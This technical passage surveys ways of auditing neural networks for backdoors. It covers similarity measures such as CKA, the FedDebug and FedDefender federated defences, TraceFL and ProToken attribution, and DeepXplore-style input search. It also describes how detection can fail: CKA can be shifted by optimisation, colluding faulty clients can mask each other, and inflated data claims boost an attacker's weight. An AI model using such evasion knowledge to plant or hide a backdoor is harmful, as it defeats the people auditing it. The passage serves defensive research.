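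Suppose that on four inputs model A gives the activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and model B gives the same points rotated by 90 degrees: (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0). The cosine between the two models' vectors is 0 on every input, and a unit-by-unit comparison would make the models look unrelated. To compute CKA, let the rows of $X$ be A's activations and the rows of $Y$ be B's. Both $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ are twice the identity matrix, so each has a norm of $\sqrt{8}$. The entries of $Y^\top X$ are 0, −2, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 8. CKA is therefore $8/(\sqrt{8}\times\sqrt{8}) = 1$, which indicates a perfect match.

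CKA is much less useful for finding something small. Let model A have a single unit, with activations 1, 1, −1 and −1 on four inputs. Model B has the same unit and a second, unrelated one at a tenth of the amplitude, so its activations are (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{4^2}{4\sqrt{4^2 + 0.04^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.0001}} \approx 0.99995$$

If two models share one direction and one of them has an extra direction with relative amplitude $\varepsilon$, the centered kernel alignment (CKA) between them is $1/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^4}$. The fourth power appears because CKA weights each direction by its variance, which is the square of its amplitude, and the norm squares the variance. An extra direction with half the amplitude of the shared one lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.97. At a tenth of the amplitude, CKA drops by 0.00005, and an auditor would have to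 notice that drop if the extra direction were a backdoor's circuit.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives small directions more weight than CKA does. It finds a weighted sum of units in each model such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the squared correlations. If each model has the shared direction plus a faint one unrelated to the other model's, CKA is 0.9999, while the mean squared canonical correlation is only 0.5. CCA would therefore make a faint backdoor easier to detect, along with every faint, harmless quirk.

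CCA is also unaffected by any invertible linear change, including stretching, which Kornblith and colleagues argue is too permissive. They prove that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any measure with this property gives the same score to all representations of full rank. They also found that the directions along which activations vary most are similar in networks trained from different seeds, so a measure that ignores the relative amount of variation along each direction discards useful information.

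Procrustes distance lies between the two. It rotates one model's activations to bring them as close as possible to the other's and measures the remaining gap:

$$d_{\text{Proc}} = \min_{R^\top R = I} \|Y - XR\|_F^2$$

When both matrices are scaled to a norm of 1, this ranges from 0 to 2. In the example with the faint extra unit, it is 0.0099, which is small but about 200 times the drop in CKA.

An auditor can also learn a map from one model's activations to another's, for instance by least squares, as in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021). The map's error on each input shows where the two models disagree, whereas CKA gives one number for the whole set of inputs. With more units than inputs, a linear map can usually fit the recorded activations exactly, so the auditor needs to test the map on inputs that weren't used to fit it. An auditor with a reference model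 can also fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's.

### Testing the measures

Researchers have judged these measures mainly by whether they respond to differences that matter and not to others. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks from different seeds and used each measure to match every layer in one network to the corresponding layer in another. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the variants of CCA. On Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, all the measures did reasonably well. This test favors measures that are unaffected by differences between seeds, but it does not check whether they would respond to a small change in one network.

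Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested both. They deleted principal components (directions ordered by variance) from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the lowest-variance ones. For each measure, they recorded when the damaged layer became further from the original than the last layer of a network trained with a different seed. They also measured how much useful information was left, using a linear probe that classified the sentiment of sentences. The probe's accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

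| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change exceeded the seed baseline | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations, detected the damage earliest. But it was also very sensitive to the seed. It placed layer 7 of one BERT further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of the first BERT. Procrustes distance performed most consistently across a larger set of benchmarks.

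Ding and colleagues also compared networks that performed similarly on ordinary data but differently on unusual data, which is close to the problem of finding a backdoor. Similarity measures computed on ordinary inputs sometimes predicted the difference in performance, but in one set of models none of them did statistically better than chance.

A year later, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can also drop sharply when nothing important has changed. Suppose two models have identical activations on $n$ inputs, except that one model moves a single input $\hat{x}$ very far away. As that distance grows, CKA approaches

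$$\frac{1}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2} \cdot \sqrt{d}$$

where the lengths are those in the unaltered model and $d$ is its effective number of directions. With 10,000 inputs, 100 effective directions and an input of typical length, CKA falls to about 0.001 even though 9,999 inputs match perfectly. The next layer's output need not change at all if its weights are at right angles to the direction of the move. Davari and colleagues also described an optimisation procedure that moves CKA up or down with little effect on a network's behaviour, which is worrying if an attacker knows that the auditor uses CKA.

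Noise can have a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that when two representations are identical except for strong, irrelevant noise in one of them, CKA can fall to around $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the shared signal and $P$ is the number of inputs. With ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.1. An auditor who relied on CKA alone could therefore miss a faint backdoor and flag a clean model with noisy units.

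*ReSi* (2024) widened the testing to 24 measures and six tests on graph, language and vision models, and treats the choice of measure as dependent on the domain and architecture. More recent studies have looked at what raises a score when models are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wider layers increase CKA by chance, and that searching many pairs of layers for the best match increases it further. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after randomly shuffling one model's inputs as

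$$\frac{\sqrt{d_A d_B}}{n-1}$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two models' effective numbers of directions. If both are 100, unrelated activations score about 0.10 on 1,000 inputs and 0.01 on 10,000. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) used 10,000 images for linear CKA because scores were stable at that size, and 30,000 for a variant that emphasises small distances.

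Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling one model's inputs many times and recalculating the score. If $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the results, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

for a measure with a maximum of 1. This tells an auditor whether two models are more alike than chance would make them. Clean models doing the same task nearly always will be, and so will a backdoored one, so the auditor still needs to know how alike clean models usually are.

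A high CKA score does not show that two models have learned the same things. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from several families on reasoning problems. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while models with random weights scored 0.864. Some of the similarity evidently comes from the architecture and the inputs. A CKA variant from *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) is designed to remove the similarity due to the inputs, and it predicted differences in accuracy on corrupted images better than ordinary CKA.

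### Do separately trained models converge?

Researchers disagree about how alike separately trained models are. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable, even if they have different architectures and one learns from images and another from text.

Much of the evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

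Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of vision and language models, with their correction for chance. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between shared neighbours and capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them.

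*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questioned the neighbour result. In a collection of only 1,024 items, two models may agree on a picture's neighbours because nothing closer is available. Increasing the pool to 15 million items reduced the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's from 0.135 to 0.008. For a picture of a car, the vision model's neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be captions that name the same make.

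Other researchers think models share more than neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the inputs in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects everything with the least total length. The trees of vision and language models also overlapped more as capability rose, although the trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to agree. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeated the evidence from neighbours.

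Shi and colleagues argue that the studies reached different results partly because they measured different things. Gröger and colleagues had taken the highest CKA over all pairs of layers before correcting for chance. On one family of language models, this correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept the same direction after the correction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". They also attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to the method, because the ten nearest items in a larger pool are much closer together, which makes agreement on them a stricter test.

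If Huh and colleagues are right, baseline variation should shrink as models improve, which should make comparisons between separately trained models more sensitive. But distances will continue to vary between clean models if Gröger and colleagues are right, and an auditor would do better to compare lists of neighbours.

The dispute is mostly about comparing image models with text models, but an auditor usually compares models of one kind. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable as the pool of inputs grew. Shi and colleagues increased the pool 64-fold and found almost no decline in the overlap between language models of one architecture trained with different seeds. They estimated that pairs of different vision models would keep about 40% of their original overlap, and vision–language pairs less than 10%.

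Neighbour lists may therefore be better than CKA for finding a faint backdoor. In a large pool, an input's nearest neighbours are almost equally close, so even a weak signal could change their order. The comparison would become finer while the baseline for models that differ only in their seed stayed about the same. None of these studies tested neighbour lists on backdoored models, and a signal that appears only with the trigger would not change the lists for ordinary inputs.

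Convergence also depends on the layer. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and only 0.274 after it. A backdoor that changes the final answer might be clearest in the later layers, where clean models also differ most.

### Measuring baseline variation

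An auditor cannot take the baseline from the literature, because it varies too much between sets of models. Parra compared the activations of language models with the same architecture on the same English sentences, and found that similarity varied widely with the training data. Models that differed only in their seed had an average CKA of 0.90 if trained on English stories, 0.81 on C and 0.69 on assembly. For models trained on different kinds of text, the average was 0.62 between C and assembly, 0.50 between Python and C, and 0.23 between Python and machine code.

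Suppose an auditor trained five clean models on the English stories and flagged any model that scored much below 0.90. A clean model trained on C would be wrongly flagged. Lowering the threshold to 0.23 to allow for any kind of training text would let almost every backdoored model pass. The clean models used to set the baseline should therefore differ in the ways that honest suppliers' models do, and as little as possible in other ways.

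The training method affects the baseline too. Shi and colleagues studied a simple linear network whose final layer can undo changes in the coordinates of the layer before. Without weight decay, which penalises large weights, each run kept traces of its random starting point, and none of 48 pairs of runs agreed to within 0.01 on CKA, however much data they had. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 training examples. Larger networks only partly followed the theory. An auditor should still match the suppliers' training settings where possible, since more data may not remove the differences between seeds.

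Narrow training can also make activations vary more between models. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), networks that learned the same single task with different seeds sometimes had quite different activations. For networks that learned two tasks at once, the lowest average CKA between seeds was 0.89.

An auditor could measure the baseline as follows:

1. Choose the layers, inputs and similarity measure before looking at the suspect. Searching for the layer with the largest difference will make any model look unusual, unless the auditor searches the clean models in the same way.
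2. Train several clean models with different seeds and everything else fixed, to measure the variation due to chance.
3. Train more on different samples of data, chosen to resemble what honest participants would have.
4. Compare every pair of clean models on the same inputs, then compare the suspect with each clean model.

Ten clean models give 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each model appears in nine of them, so one unusual model can distort a fifth of the results. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) handles this by training ten models per condition and repeating the analysis ten times, leaving out a different model each time. If the baseline changes a lot when one model is left out, the auditor needs more models.

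The clean models and the suspect must also be given the same inputs. In Usama and Chang's experiment, the average CKA between models was 0.897 on problems that most of them got wrong and 0.830 on problems that most got right. The choice of problems alone produced this gap of 0.067, which is over a thousand times the drop caused by the faint extra unit in the earlier example.

Measuring the baseline takes the least training when models share a starting point. A federated server can train clean copies from the current shared model, if it has or can generate suitable data, and an auditor of fine-tunes can do the same from the base model. Training ten large language models from scratch is usually impractical, and smaller ones may be a poor substitute. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-token probabilities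 across models trained with different seeds. After an early period of divergence, larger models grew more alike again, but smaller ones never did. If activations follow the same pattern, a baseline from small models would overestimate how much large ones normally vary, and a backdoor's effect could be mistaken for normal variation.

Some comparisons have a much smaller baseline. An auditor can calculate CKA between every two layers within each model and compare the resulting tables, which doesn't require matching units between models. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), such tables had correlations above 0.99 across three seeds. But a backdoor might change the tables just as little, so a small baseline is not enough reason to choose a measure. To test this, the auditor can plant a known backdoor in a copy of a clean model and check whether the change exceeds the variation among clean models.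 Ding and colleagues ran a similar test by deleting components from BERT.

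## Comparing federated clients on random inputs

A federated server can make the simplest comparison of activations, because its clients' models already match unit by unit. In DifFense, Kim, Chen and Koushanfar (2022) used differential testing to defend against federated backdoors. FedDebug followed a year later and applies McKeeman's method to activations more or less directly. Gill and colleagues built it to find clients with mislabelled data, then adapted it in FedDefender to detect backdoors.

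The server has no test images, so FedDebug makes its own from random noise. The labels that the clients' models give this noise are not much help. Gill and colleagues explained in a conference talk that three clients might label the same noise "cat", "dog" and "bird", but noise has no correct label, so the disagreement is not evidence of a fault. FedDebug therefore looks at which units are active.

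### How FedDebug names a client

The procedure has four steps.

1. The server generates a pool of 1,000 random images in the size and format that the clients' models accept. It draws the pixel values with a formula that engineers normally use to set a new network's starting weights.
2. It runs the images through every client's model. It keeps an image if at least five clients predict the same label and if that particular group of clients has not already agreed on an earlier image. By default, it stops after finding ten such images.
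3. For each image it has kept, it lists the units that are active in each model, meaning those with an activation above 0.003.
4. It leaves out one client at a time and counts the units that are active in all the others. It treats the group with the most shared units as honest and names the client left out.

Gill and colleagues compare the second step to code coverage, where a tester looks for a small set of tests that exercises as much of a program as possible. Agreement on a label only helps to select the images, and the fourth step compares all the clients, including those that disagreed.

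Suppose that there are four clients and that an image activates these units:

- A: 1, 2, 3, 5, 6
- B: 1, 2, 3, 5, 7
- C: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8
- D: 1, 2, 4, 6, 7

| Client left out | Units active in all the others | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 2 |
| B | 1, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 2 | 2 |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 |

Leaving out D gives the largest count, so FedDebug flags D. The search takes little compute because the server runs each model only once per image. With 30 clients, choosing an image and flagging a client took less than a second, compared with more than two minutes for a round of training.

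FedDebug always flags a client, even when every client is clean, because some group always ranks highest. If several groups tie, the published algorithm keeps the first one it tried. Given four identical clean models, it would flag whichever client it left out first.

Always naming a client is reasonable for debugging. In the scenario Gill and colleagues describe, a developer turns to FedDebug after several hospitals report that training is going badly, so there is already reason to think one of them is faulty. By default, FedDebug then bars the named client from further training, and the developer can retrain the shared model without it. An auditor looking for a backdoor has no such warning. Suppose the auditor runs FedDebug on one image in every round, one round in 50 contains a backdoored client, and FedDebug finds that client every time. It would still name a clean client in the other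 49 of every 50 rounds.

### Only missing units count

The fourth step has a limitation that is easier to see in symbols. Let $S_j$ be the set of units active in client $j$, and let $m_i$ be the number of units active in every client except $i$. Then

$$\Big|\bigcap_{j \ne i} S_j\Big| = \Big|\bigcap_{j} S_j\Big| + m_i$$

The first term on the right is the same whichever client the server leaves out. FedDebug therefore flags the client with the largest $m_i$, the number of units that are active in every client except $i$. In the example, $m_D$ is 2 because only D lacks units 3 and 5, and $m$ is 0 for the other clients. Units active only in D, such as unit 4, don't affect the result, however many there are.

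This matters for backdoors because Gu and colleagues found units in their street-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. Even if a random image activated such a unit, FedDebug's count would stay the same. FedDebug can detect a backdoor only if planting it also switches off units that stay on in clean models, which may well happen but isn't guaranteed. The server could also count the units that are active in just one client. In the example, this would flag unit 4 in D, but also unit 8 in C, which is clean.

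Two clients with the same fault can also keep FedDebug from finding either one. Suppose a fifth client, E, has the same fault as D and activates units 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Leaving out D no longer adds units 3 and 5 to the shared set, because E doesn't activate them either. Every group of four now shares only units 1 and 2, and if the search starts by leaving out A, FedDebug names A as the faulty client.

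### Results with mislabelled data

Gill and colleagues tested FedDebug on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They made a client faulty by changing the labels on a share of its training images, called the noise rate. Most tests used a noise rate of 1, so every label was wrong. In 36 settings, covering three network architectures, one client among 10, 30 or 50 was faulty. FedDebug identified the faulty client on all 3,600 test images.

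FedDebug's main tests use such a severe fault because milder ones hardly harmed the shared model. With one faulty client in ten and a noise rate of 0.7, the shared model's accuracy fell by only about five percentage points. Developers can reasonably care less about mild faults, but this choice means that the main results come from the easiest cases. At a noise rate of 0.4, FedDebug identified the faulty client on about 58% of images with the DenseNet architecture and 87.5% with ResNet, compared with 10% for picking one of the ten clients at random.

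Whether the server can find the faulty client by voting over many images depends on how FedDebug's 58% average is spread across runs. If FedDebug is right on 58% of images in every run, the vote will usually find the faulty client. If it is right on nearly every image in some runs and wrong on nearly every image in others, voting will not help.

To find several faulty clients, the researchers ran FedDebug repeatedly, removing the client it flagged after each run. Accuracy averaged 90.3% across 32 settings with two to seven faulty clients, and it varied with the architecture and the number of clients.

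| Architecture | Average accuracy with 30 clients | Average accuracy with 50 clients |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 100% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

For ResNet-50 with 50 clients, accuracy ranged from 50% to 80%. Gill and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the architecture, which they think learns poorer features, and to the smaller amount of data per client. But with only one faulty client among the 50, accuracy for ResNet-50 was 100%, so the additional faulty clients seem to be part of the problem, perhaps because they hid one another as D and E do. Faulty clients don't always hide one another this way, since FedDebug found nearly all of the seven faulty clients among 30. Clients with different labelling mistakes may each fail to activate different units, which would make them hide each other less.

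Repeated removal also requires the server to know how many clients are faulty, because the published algorithm has no stopping rule and will keep flagging clients after it has removed every faulty one.

Accuracy was also lower in larger federations, at 75% with two faulty clients among 400. Gill and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 75% to 85% when each client had 1,700 images instead of 850. Both results may well come from the same runs, because dividing FEMNIST's 340,000 training images among 400 clients gives each 850, and dividing them among 200 gives each 1,700. If so, the experiment cannot separate the effect of more clients from the effect of less data per client.

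The researchers chose the threshold of 0.003 through similar experiments, trying a range of values on federations of 30 clients, five of which they knew to be faulty. Average accuracy was 100% at 0.003 and 73.5% at 0.5. A server without known faulty clients can't tune the threshold this way unless it makes a faulty client from a copy of the shared model.

A bad threshold can make FedDebug flag the wrong client on most inputs. Gill and colleagues later provided a version of FedDebug for Flower, a widely used software framework for federated learning. In one of its demonstrations, client 0 is faulty and the threshold is 0.7. FedDebug flags client 5, which is clean, on seven of the ten images and client 0 on the other three, so a majority vote would have removed the wrong client.

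### Why a backdoor is a harder test

Training a client only on wrong labels overwrites much of what the shared model has learned. Every training image pushes the client's weights away from those of the honest clients, so it isn't surprising that its units respond differently even to noise. A backdoored client can train mostly on ordinary images with correct labels, which push its weights in roughly the same direction as the other clients' weights. Only the triggered images push them elsewhere.

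The tests at lower noise rates are closer to this situation, but they are still easier. A client with 40% of its labels wrong learns incorrect answers to ordinary images, while a successful backdoor does not change the model's answers to them.

A labelled test set would expose a client trained on entirely wrong labels, but not a well-made backdoor. FedDebug's results therefore show that comparing activations can replace a missing test set. Testing whether it can also find faults that a test set would miss requires experiments with backdoors.

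### FedDefender's votes

Gill and colleagues ran such experiments in *FedDefender*. The server generates at least 100 random images and runs the leave-one-out comparison on each, this time counting a unit as active if its activation is above zero. Each image gives one vote against one client. If client $k$ receives a share $v_k$ of the votes and the cut-off is $\theta$, the server replaces the number of training images that the client claims to have with

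$$n_k' = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v_k > \theta \\ n_{\min}(1 - v_k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest number that any client claimed. It then averages the models as usual, with these numbers as weights. In the researchers' example, there are ten clients and the cut-off is 0.5. Client 3 receives 60 of 100 votes, so the server ignores its model. Clients 1 and 7 receive 20 votes each and lose a fifth of their weight, although nothing suggests that either is malicious.

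The shares add up to 1, so at most one client can receive more than half of the votes. With a cut-off of 0.5, FedDefender can therefore remove only one client per round. Two attackers who split the votes evenly would both remain. A lower cut-off could catch both, but would make it easier to exclude an honest client.

The experiments had 20 or 30 clients, one of them malicious in each round. They used MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST, which consists of pictures of clothing. The attacker added a trigger of 4 × 4 pixels to its training images and claimed to have 20 times as many images as it really had. This matters because the server weights each model by the amount of data behind it. If there are $K$ clients with equal amounts of data and one multiplies its claim by $s$, its share of the average is

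$$\frac{s}{K - 1 + s}$$

With 20 clients, an honest client has a 5% share of the new model. An attacker that multiplies its claim by 20 raises its share to 51%, more than the other 19 clients combined. With 30 clients, the same multiplication gives the attacker 41%. On FashionMNIST with 20 clients, the attack failed without this multiplication.

FedDefender reduced the attack success rate to about 10% without lowering the shared model's accuracy. Both datasets have ten classes, so 10% is about what chance would give. If triggered images came from every class, a clean model would put roughly a tenth of them in the attacker's chosen class because they belong there. The researchers also tried norm clipping, which limits how far a client's update can move the weights, but it didn't stop the attack and it lowered accuracy. Norm clipping is a weak comparison because the attacker's boost came from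 the number of images it claimed, not the size of its update.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the votes identified the attacker. FedDefender's formula removes the 20-fold boost from any client that receives even a few votes, because it replaces the number of images the client claims with the smallest claimed number. The attack had failed on FashionMNIST without the boost, so this correction might have prevented some attacks even when the voting was poor. An experiment on MNIST suggests that the correction was not enough by itself, since FedDefender could not stop the attack there unless the server discarded the suspect's model completely. But the unboosted attack had failed on a different dataset, and Gill and colleagues did not test the correction without the votes.

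They also don't say how many of the attacker's images had no trigger. If every image had one, the attacker's model would learn nothing from ordinary images in that round, and it could stand out for much the same reason as a client with wrong labels. An attacker who mixed in many clean images would probably be harder to find.

### What FedDefender's tests left out

Gill and colleagues measured the shared model's accuracy and attack success rate, but they did not report how often FedDefender flagged the malicious client or an honest one. They also ran a test with 20 clean clients, which they describe as an evaluation of the false positive rate, but they again compared the shared model's accuracy. Accuracy is a poor substitute for that rate because if the server wrongly excluded one of 20 clients with similar data, the shared model would lose only about 5% of its training images in that round,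 and its accuracy might hardly change.

The clients' data also came from a random split, so honest clients were fairly similar. Gill and colleagues leave several attackers, uneven data and other architectures to future work. The attacker did not try to make its activations look normal. Gill's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Interpretability and Debugging for Distributed Privacy Preserving Machine Learning*, still lists clients who craft their updates to evade this kind of test as a problem to investigate.

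### When honest clients have different data

The original tests of FedDebug included clients with different amounts of data, but not clients with deliberately different mixtures of classes. *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023), a later paper by the same group, gives some idea of how this kind of uneven data affects the comparison. It tested FedDebug again under harder conditions, with ten clients, classes divided unevenly among them, and a much narrower fault in one client. In the colon pathology data, for example, that client's images of "cancer-associated stroma" were labelled "adipose" (fat).

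The parameter $\alpha$ controls how unevenly classes are distributed across clients. At 100, every client has nearly the same mixture of classes, and at lower values a client's data may come mostly from a few classes. The table gives the share of cases in which FedDebug identified the faulty client.

| Dataset | $\alpha$ = 0.3 (most uneven) | $\alpha$ = 0.7 | $\alpha$ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT scans | 0% | 21.5% | 44.4% |
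| Colon pathology | 0% | 54.7% | 68.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 11.3% | 22% |
| MNIST | 14% | 86% | 36% |

The average is 32%, compared with 100% for a single faulty client in the original tests. Random guessing among ten clients would be right 10% of the time, so a score of 0% suggests that FedDebug systematically picked clean clients. This is probably because a hospital with an unusual mix of diseases differs more from the other hospitals than one with a single wrong label does. The results for CIFAR-10 and MNIST do not improve steadily as the data become more even, so individual figures in the table may depend a good deal on chance.

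The retest changed both the fault and the data distribution, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. The combination is still realistic for an auditor, because a backdoor is also a narrow fault and real hospitals rarely have the same mix of patients.

FedDefender uses the same leave-one-out comparison, so it probably has the same weakness. Voting over 100 random images reduces the effect of any one unusual image, but it would not correct this weakness, because every image tests the same ten models. If an honest client stands out because of its data, it may do so on most of the images. It would then get most of the votes, and FedDefender would exclude it from the round.

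### Retests and later tools

These retests are informative but are not independent replications, because Gill wrote the Flower version and the same three researchers wrote *FedDebug* and *TraceFL*. The Flower version extended the evidence a little by running FedDebug over several rounds of training, where the original experiments had used one. It found the faulty client on every image in a small example with uneven classes. The conference that published *FedDebug* gave it badges for code that is available, works and can be reused. Gill and colleagues gave the reviewers scaled-down experiments that used five clients and two passes through the training data by default. The badges are good evidence that other people can run the code, but they do not confirm the published accuracy figures.

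The group's newer tools start from a suspicious output. TraceFL takes a prediction by the shared model and estimates which client was most responsible for it. Because the server makes the shared model by averaging, each unit's weights are a weighted sum of the clients' weights, and TraceFL can divide the unit's input among them. If $z_i$ are the activations that feed unit $j$, $w_{k,i}$ are client $k$'s weights for that unit and $p_k$ is the client's share of the average, the client's contribution through that unit is

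$$c_j \, p_k \sum_i w_{k,i} z_i$$

where $c_j$ measures how much the prediction would change if the unit's activation changed slightly. TraceFL adds up the contributions over all units, giving more weight to later layers, and ranks the clients. In the tests with narrow labelling faults, it found the right client 99.3% of the time, in 18 settings that included text as well as images.

The comparison with FedDebug's 32% is not quite fair, because TraceFL starts from a wrong prediction, while FedDebug uses only random inputs. Needing a wrong prediction also limits TraceFL's usefulness to an auditor. To trace a backdoor to a client, someone must already have an input that contains the trigger and have noticed that the output was wrong.

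ProToken, which Gill describes in the dissertation, applies a similar method to language models, token by token. Gill planted backdoors in some clients to know which ones were responsible for a triggered response. ProToken identified the right clients 98.62% of the time on average, across four models and four subject areas. Gill knew the trigger here too, so the result is evidence that ProToken can trace a known backdoor to its source, but little evidence that it can find an unknown one.

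Gill and colleagues have suggested replacing the noise with more realistic synthetic images when nobody has seen the trigger. A generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images resembling its training data, could generate these images, but a server without any real images would first need to find a suitable network.

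## Choosing inputs that bring out a difference

Once the activations are comparable, the auditor has to decide which inputs to run. A backdoor's trigger is much harder to hit by chance than a compiler bug. A compiler tester can generate inputs at random because many different programs expose the same bug. For example, the faulty comparison in Ubuntu's version of GCC probably affected many programs that compared a signed byte with an unsigned one.

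### How rarely random inputs contain a trigger

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and its trigger is one exact sequence of three. The number of possible sequences is

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$$

so a random three-token prompt has a chance of one in 1.25 × 10¹⁴ of being the trigger. In 200,000 tests, roughly the number in Regehr's overnight run, a tester would have an 18% chance of seeing a compiler bug that shows up in one program in a million. The chance of hitting the trigger would be one in 625 million.

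Using longer random prompts lets the auditor try only about three times as many three-token sequences for the same amount of computing. A 1,000-token prompt contains 998 overlapping three-token sequences, so it is almost 1,000 times as likely to include a three-token trigger as a three-token prompt is, but the model also has to process over 300 times as much text.

Random noise is also unlikely to contain an image trigger. Suppose the trigger is a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of a colour photograph, which has 27 brightness values, three for each pixel. Even if the backdoor accepts any value in the top tenth of the range, an image of uniform random noise has a one in 10²⁷ chance of containing the square.

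Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, compare this to a program that fails only when its input is the number 0xdeadbeef. That is one value among 4.3 billion, so random testing will probably miss it. Their neural network example is an image classifier that fails only when its units for "nose" and "red" are both strongly active. A photograph of a clown might expose the fault, but few test sets contain one.

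An auditor can search for inputs that make the models disagree, or use inputs without the trigger and hope that the backdoor also affects how the model processes them. FedDefender takes the second approach, using random noise as input.

### Searching for disagreement

Searching a network is easier than searching a program, because a network's output usually changes gradually. When a program checks whether its input equals 0xdeadbeef, a near miss has the same effect as any other wrong number. With a network, the auditor can calculate how each pixel affects the output and change the image in the most useful direction. Training uses nearly the same calculation, but to adjust the weights instead of the image.

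DeepXplore starts with an unlabelled image $x$ that every model puts in the same class $c$. It picks one model $j$ at random and alters the image step by step to increase

$$\sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)_c - \lambda_1 F_j(x)_c + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)_c$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to class $c$. The first two terms reward images that model $j$ moves out of the class while the others keep them in. The last term is the activation of a unit $n$ that no earlier test has switched on, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control how much each term counts.

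Suppose two models classify pictures as cars or faces. The first gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a car, and the second gives it 0.8. Darkening the photograph by one step lowers the first probability by 0.01 and the second by 0.05. If each further step has the same effect, the probabilities after seven steps are 0.83 and 0.45, and the second model classifies the car as a face. Pei and colleagues found a real case like this in a network built on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design for self-driving cars. It correctly steered left in one picture but steered right, into the guardrail, in a slightly darker version.

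DeepXplore restricted its changes to keep the images realistic. For example, it could change the brightness of the whole picture or add small black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens. An auditor looking for backdoors would need to choose these restrictions carefully, because they also limit which triggers the search can produce, and a search that changes only the lighting can't add a yellow square to a stop sign.

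The term that rewards activating inactive units could be useful in an audit, because Gu and colleagues found units in their street-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. Ten ordinary test inputs chosen at random strongly activated no more than 34% of the units in any of the fifteen networks that Pei and colleagues examined. Including the term made the altered images more varied, but it reduced the number of disagreements, from 871 to 776 in one experiment with handwritten digits. Pei and colleagues did not try it on a network with a backdoor.

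### Too many disagreements, or none

From 2,000 starting inputs for each network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements, taking about a second for each on average on a laptop. The networks included image classifiers, driving models and malware detectors.

These networks disagreed on most of the inputs that the search produced, even though nobody had planted backdoors in them. A disagreement found this way is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor when the models come from separate training runs.

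Nearly identical models have the opposite problem. Pei and colleagues trained a small network on 60,000 handwritten digits, then trained variants on slightly different data and counted how many steps the search needed to find an input on which each variant disagreed with the original.

| Training images that differed | Average steps to the first disagreement |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 257 |
| 1,000 | 504 |
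| 100 | 616 |
| 1 | None found in 1,000 steps |

An attacker usually poisons more than one image, so this limit doesn't necessarily hide a backdoor. But the search will be slowest on the most similar models, whose disagreements are the most informative.

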